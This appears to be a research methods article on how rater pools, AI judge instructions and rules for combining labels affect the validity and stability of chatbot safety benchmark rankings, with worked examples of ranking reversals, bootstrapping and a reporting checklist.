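| One tendency, basic formula | 0.470 |
| One tendency, best version | 0.322 |
| Three tendencies, one for each type of request | 0.258 |
| Seven tendencies, one for each topic | 0.255 |

The 0.470 figure understates how well a single tendency can do, because an even simpler one-tendency formula reached 0.330. Compared with that formula, the best of the one-tendency versions, assuming three tendencies raises the typical probability given to the actual result from about 72% to 77%.

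The three types are direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. The copyright items differed most clearly from the others, probably because reproducing a text depends on whether the model memorised it. Without the copyright items, two tendencies still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 against 0.293). Suppose one model fails 100 copyright items and another fails 100 direct requests for dangerous help. Both pass 298 of the 398 items, so HarmBench would rank them as equally safe, even if people had confirmed every label.

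Some of this structure may come from the AI judges. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and had it label six models' replies to HarmBench. The share of replies labeled harmful varied by 39.6 percentage points between versions for copyright items, and by no more than 5.4 points for any other topic. The copyright items could therefore differ from the rest partly because AI judges have no settled standard for them.

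*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares whole benchmarks, using an idea the psychologists Campbell and Fiske proposed in 1959. Measures of the same concept should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should correlate less (discriminant validity). Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by the concept each is said to measure, and correlated the model rankings. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

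Many correlations between safety benchmarks for the same concept, whether refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content, were close to zero or negative, so a model that ranks well on one bias benchmark may rank badly on another. The benchmarks may still be sound, because "bias" may cover several unrelated things. In a smaller comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, two benchmarks tended to rank models more similarly when both used an AI judge than when both measured the same concept. Benchmarks can therefore agree partly because they use the same kind of rater.

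BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, failed the second test. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average. A typical item says that Maria and John go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason poorly. Hardly anyone would dispute the label, but agreement with it doesn't show whether the benchmark measures bias or reasoning.

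### A reporting list

A report that gives a validity coefficient therefore needs separate evidence about what the score measures. Readers can interpret the coefficient only if the report also describes the labels.

| What to report | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| What the label records: a breach of a stated rule, the rater's own opinion, or a guess about other people's reactions | Disagreement about a rule may be error, while disagreement between opinions may be a finding |
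| Who rated: how they were recruited, where they live, relevant identities, attitudes and experience, and who was removed | The coefficient applies only to people like these |
| How many raters judged each item, and how many items each rater judged | Small panels give unstable labels, and one rater's habits can affect many items |
| The reliability of the combined label, and how it was calculated | A low coefficient may come from noisy labels instead of a poor score |
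| The coefficient and its ceiling for each group, with margins of error | A coefficient for the whole pool depends on its mix and can hide a group that the score fits badly |
| The combining rule, including weights and ties | The same votes can produce different labels |
| The share of contested items, and the definition of "contested" | It shows how many labels other raters might change |

If an AI judge supplied the labels, reporting who rated means giving the exact model and the full text of its instructions, as Zhang's results show. If the developer validated that judge against people, readers also need to know who those people were. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three AI judges on a dataset in which crowd workers and experts had compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. All three judges agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage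 points. A developer could therefore report higher agreement "with humans" by choosing crowd workers for the comparison.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate-speech datasets and found only seven with any information about raters' earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

The reliability entry is easy to get wrong. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) recommends reporting the reliability of the combined label, since that is what people use, rather than that of a single rater. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) lists three figures that can be mistaken for agreement between raters in a given language: an average over all languages in a collection, an AI judge's agreement with people, and a check by one validator. It also notes that having fewer raters per item limits people's exposure to abusive material. A developer who uses fewer raters should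 report the number and accept a wider margin of error.

"Contested" has no standard definition. A simple definition is that an item is contested if the majorities of two groups of raters disagree. Another is that at least 30% of raters disagree with the overall majority. The first is more useful for testing a ranking, but it requires enough raters from each group.

Releasing each rater's labels under an anonymous identifier lets other researchers recalculate most of these entries. Jha examined four datasets and could compare rater pools in only two. Of the other two, one had a single rater per conversation and one contained only averages.

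### Working out where a ranking reverses

Suppose raters from two groups judge the outputs of two chatbots, X and Y. Group A flags 10% of X's outputs and 20% of Y's. Group B flags 30% of X's and 15% of Y's. If *a* is group A's share of the pool, and the developer averages all the labels, the unsafe rates are

X: 0.10*a* + 0.30(1 − *a*) = 0.30 − 0.20*a*

Y: 0.20*a* + 0.15(1 − *a*) = 0.15 + 0.05*a*.

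X looks safer only when its rate, 0.30 − 0.20*a*, is less than 0.15 + 0.05*a*, which happens when group A makes up more than 60% of the pool. At exactly 60%, both chatbots have an unsafe rate of 18%.

The rule for combining ratings can move that point. If the members of each group always agree with one another and the developer takes a majority vote on each output, the larger group decides every label, so X looks safer as soon as group A makes up more than 50% of the raters. With 55% of raters from group A, averaging puts Y ahead (17.8% against 19% for X), while voting puts X ahead (10% against 20% for Y).

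This calculation needs only four numbers, which any developer with labels from two groups can publish. Readers can then use whatever mix of the two groups matters to them. For example, a company that expects 40% of its users to resemble group A should expect 22% of X's outputs and 17% of Y's to be flagged.

### Resampling the raters

The four percentages are themselves estimates, and another sample from the same two groups would give slightly different ones. A developer can find out how much this matters by resampling, also called bootstrapping:

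1. Draw raters at random from group A, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group. Some people will appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for group B.
2. Draw prompts with replacement in the same way, keeping X's and Y's replies to each prompt together.
3. Recalculate the unsafe rates, using the chosen weights and combining rule, and note which chatbot has the lower rate.
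4. Repeat this 1,000 times and report how often the order differs from the original one.

Drawing from each group separately keeps the mix fixed, so the developer can repeat the procedure for several mixes. The next table shows roughly what the results would be if each group had 50 raters and every rater judged every output. It assumes that the gap between a rater's flag rates for Y and X has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points within each group. For simplicity, it leaves out step 2.

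| Weight on group A | X flagged | Y flagged | Resamples in which X looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 19.5% | 99.8% |
| 70% | 16% | 18.5% | 88% |
| 60% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% | 17.5% | 11% |
| 30% | 24% | 16.5% | Under 0.1% |

At a weight of 70%, X is ahead, but the order flips in 12% of resamples. With 200 raters in each group, it would flip in only about 1%. The crossover would stay at 60%, because adding raters does not reduce the disagreement between the groups. A developer who resampled at only one weight could report a very stable ranking that reverses for a different population.

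Each rater's labels have to stay together in the first step. If a strict rater judged 350 conversations, that strictness affects all 350. Drawing new raters separately for each conversation would average it out and make the result look too certain. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. Using DICES-350, they simulated one system that imitated the raters and another that did the same with 30% of its answers changed at random. They calculated a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large if the systems were equally good. With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when they drew whole raters and 0.019 when they drew raters separately for each conversation.

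The difference was larger in Kumar's toxicity data, where the same few people rated batches of 20 comments. Detecting the worse system by its accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation left out the batches and 2,500 when it included them. Few developers could account for batches with existing data, since public datasets often omit rater identifiers.

### How often real rankings change

Jha's study directly tests replacing one rater pool with another. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each pair of replies. On the 2,885 pairs where each panel was unanimous, the two panels chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both panels ranked the six models in the same order. The disagreements mostly cancelled out in the averages, as they did between Goyal's rater pools.

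The models kept the same order partly by luck. When crowd raters replaced experts, the shifts in the models' win rates had a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that at least one model would change places 28% of the time with six models, 86% with ten, and almost always with twenty. The estimates for ten and twenty models assume that the models are evenly spaced and that the shifts follow a bell curve. Some of the shift also reflects ordinary disagreement, since two experts judging the same pair disagreed half the time. The raters judged which reply was better rather than how harmful each reply was, so rankings based on harm could be more or less stable.

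*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, by Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) of the recruitment platform Prolific, found larger changes. More than 23,000 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among British people over 55. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to rank reliably, so some of these differences are due to chance. When the question was about trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons were ties, so these data are much weaker evidence of which model people consider safest.

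Zhang's study shows how to report flips for each pair of systems. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order between at least two versions of the judge's instructions in 83.6% of resamples of the HarmBench prompts. The figure was 1% or less for every pair that included DeepSeek V3, which had the highest harmful rate. These percentages are higher than an ordinary flip rate would be, because a single disagreement among 12 versions counts as a reversal. Readers can still use the table to see which comparisons to trust, which they couldn't do with one stability figure for the whole ranking.

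### What to conclude from a ranking

If X has the lower unsafe rate in every relevant group, and the order rarely flips when the developer resamples, a reader can conclude that people like these raters would flag X less often on prompts like these. X could still be unsafe, since the ranking is only a comparison. A stable order also doesn't mean that individual labels are stable, as Jha's 9.2% shows. Someone who uses the labels to train a classifier or decide which replies to remove needs evidence about the individual items.

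When the order reverses between groups and each group's own result is stable, there is no single answer to which chatbot is safer. The developer should publish both orders and the crossover point, then examine the outputs that caused the reversal. Group B might object to one kind of joke that X often makes, which the developer could fix without deciding whose opinion counts. If a buyer has to choose before any such fix, the choice depends on who will use the chatbot and how much weight each group should have. By contrast, a flip rate near 50% within one group means the data cannot separate the two chatbots for that group.

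Many reports give only one unsafe rate for each system, which doesn't show whether their rankings would survive a change of raters. Reporting the share of contested items would at least limit how far the gap between two systems could move. Suppose each output has one label, and chatbot X's unsafe rate is 16% while chatbot Y's is 18.5%. If other plausible raters would change the labels of at most 5% of each chatbot's outputs, the gap could move by up to 10 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking. If Y's rate were 28%, the gap would be 12 points, and no such change could reverse it.

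Without that figure, a buyer can have a panel of its own users label a sample. With 200 outputs from each chatbot, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, before allowing for disagreement within the panel. A sample of that size is large enough to check a gap of 12 points but not one of 2.5.
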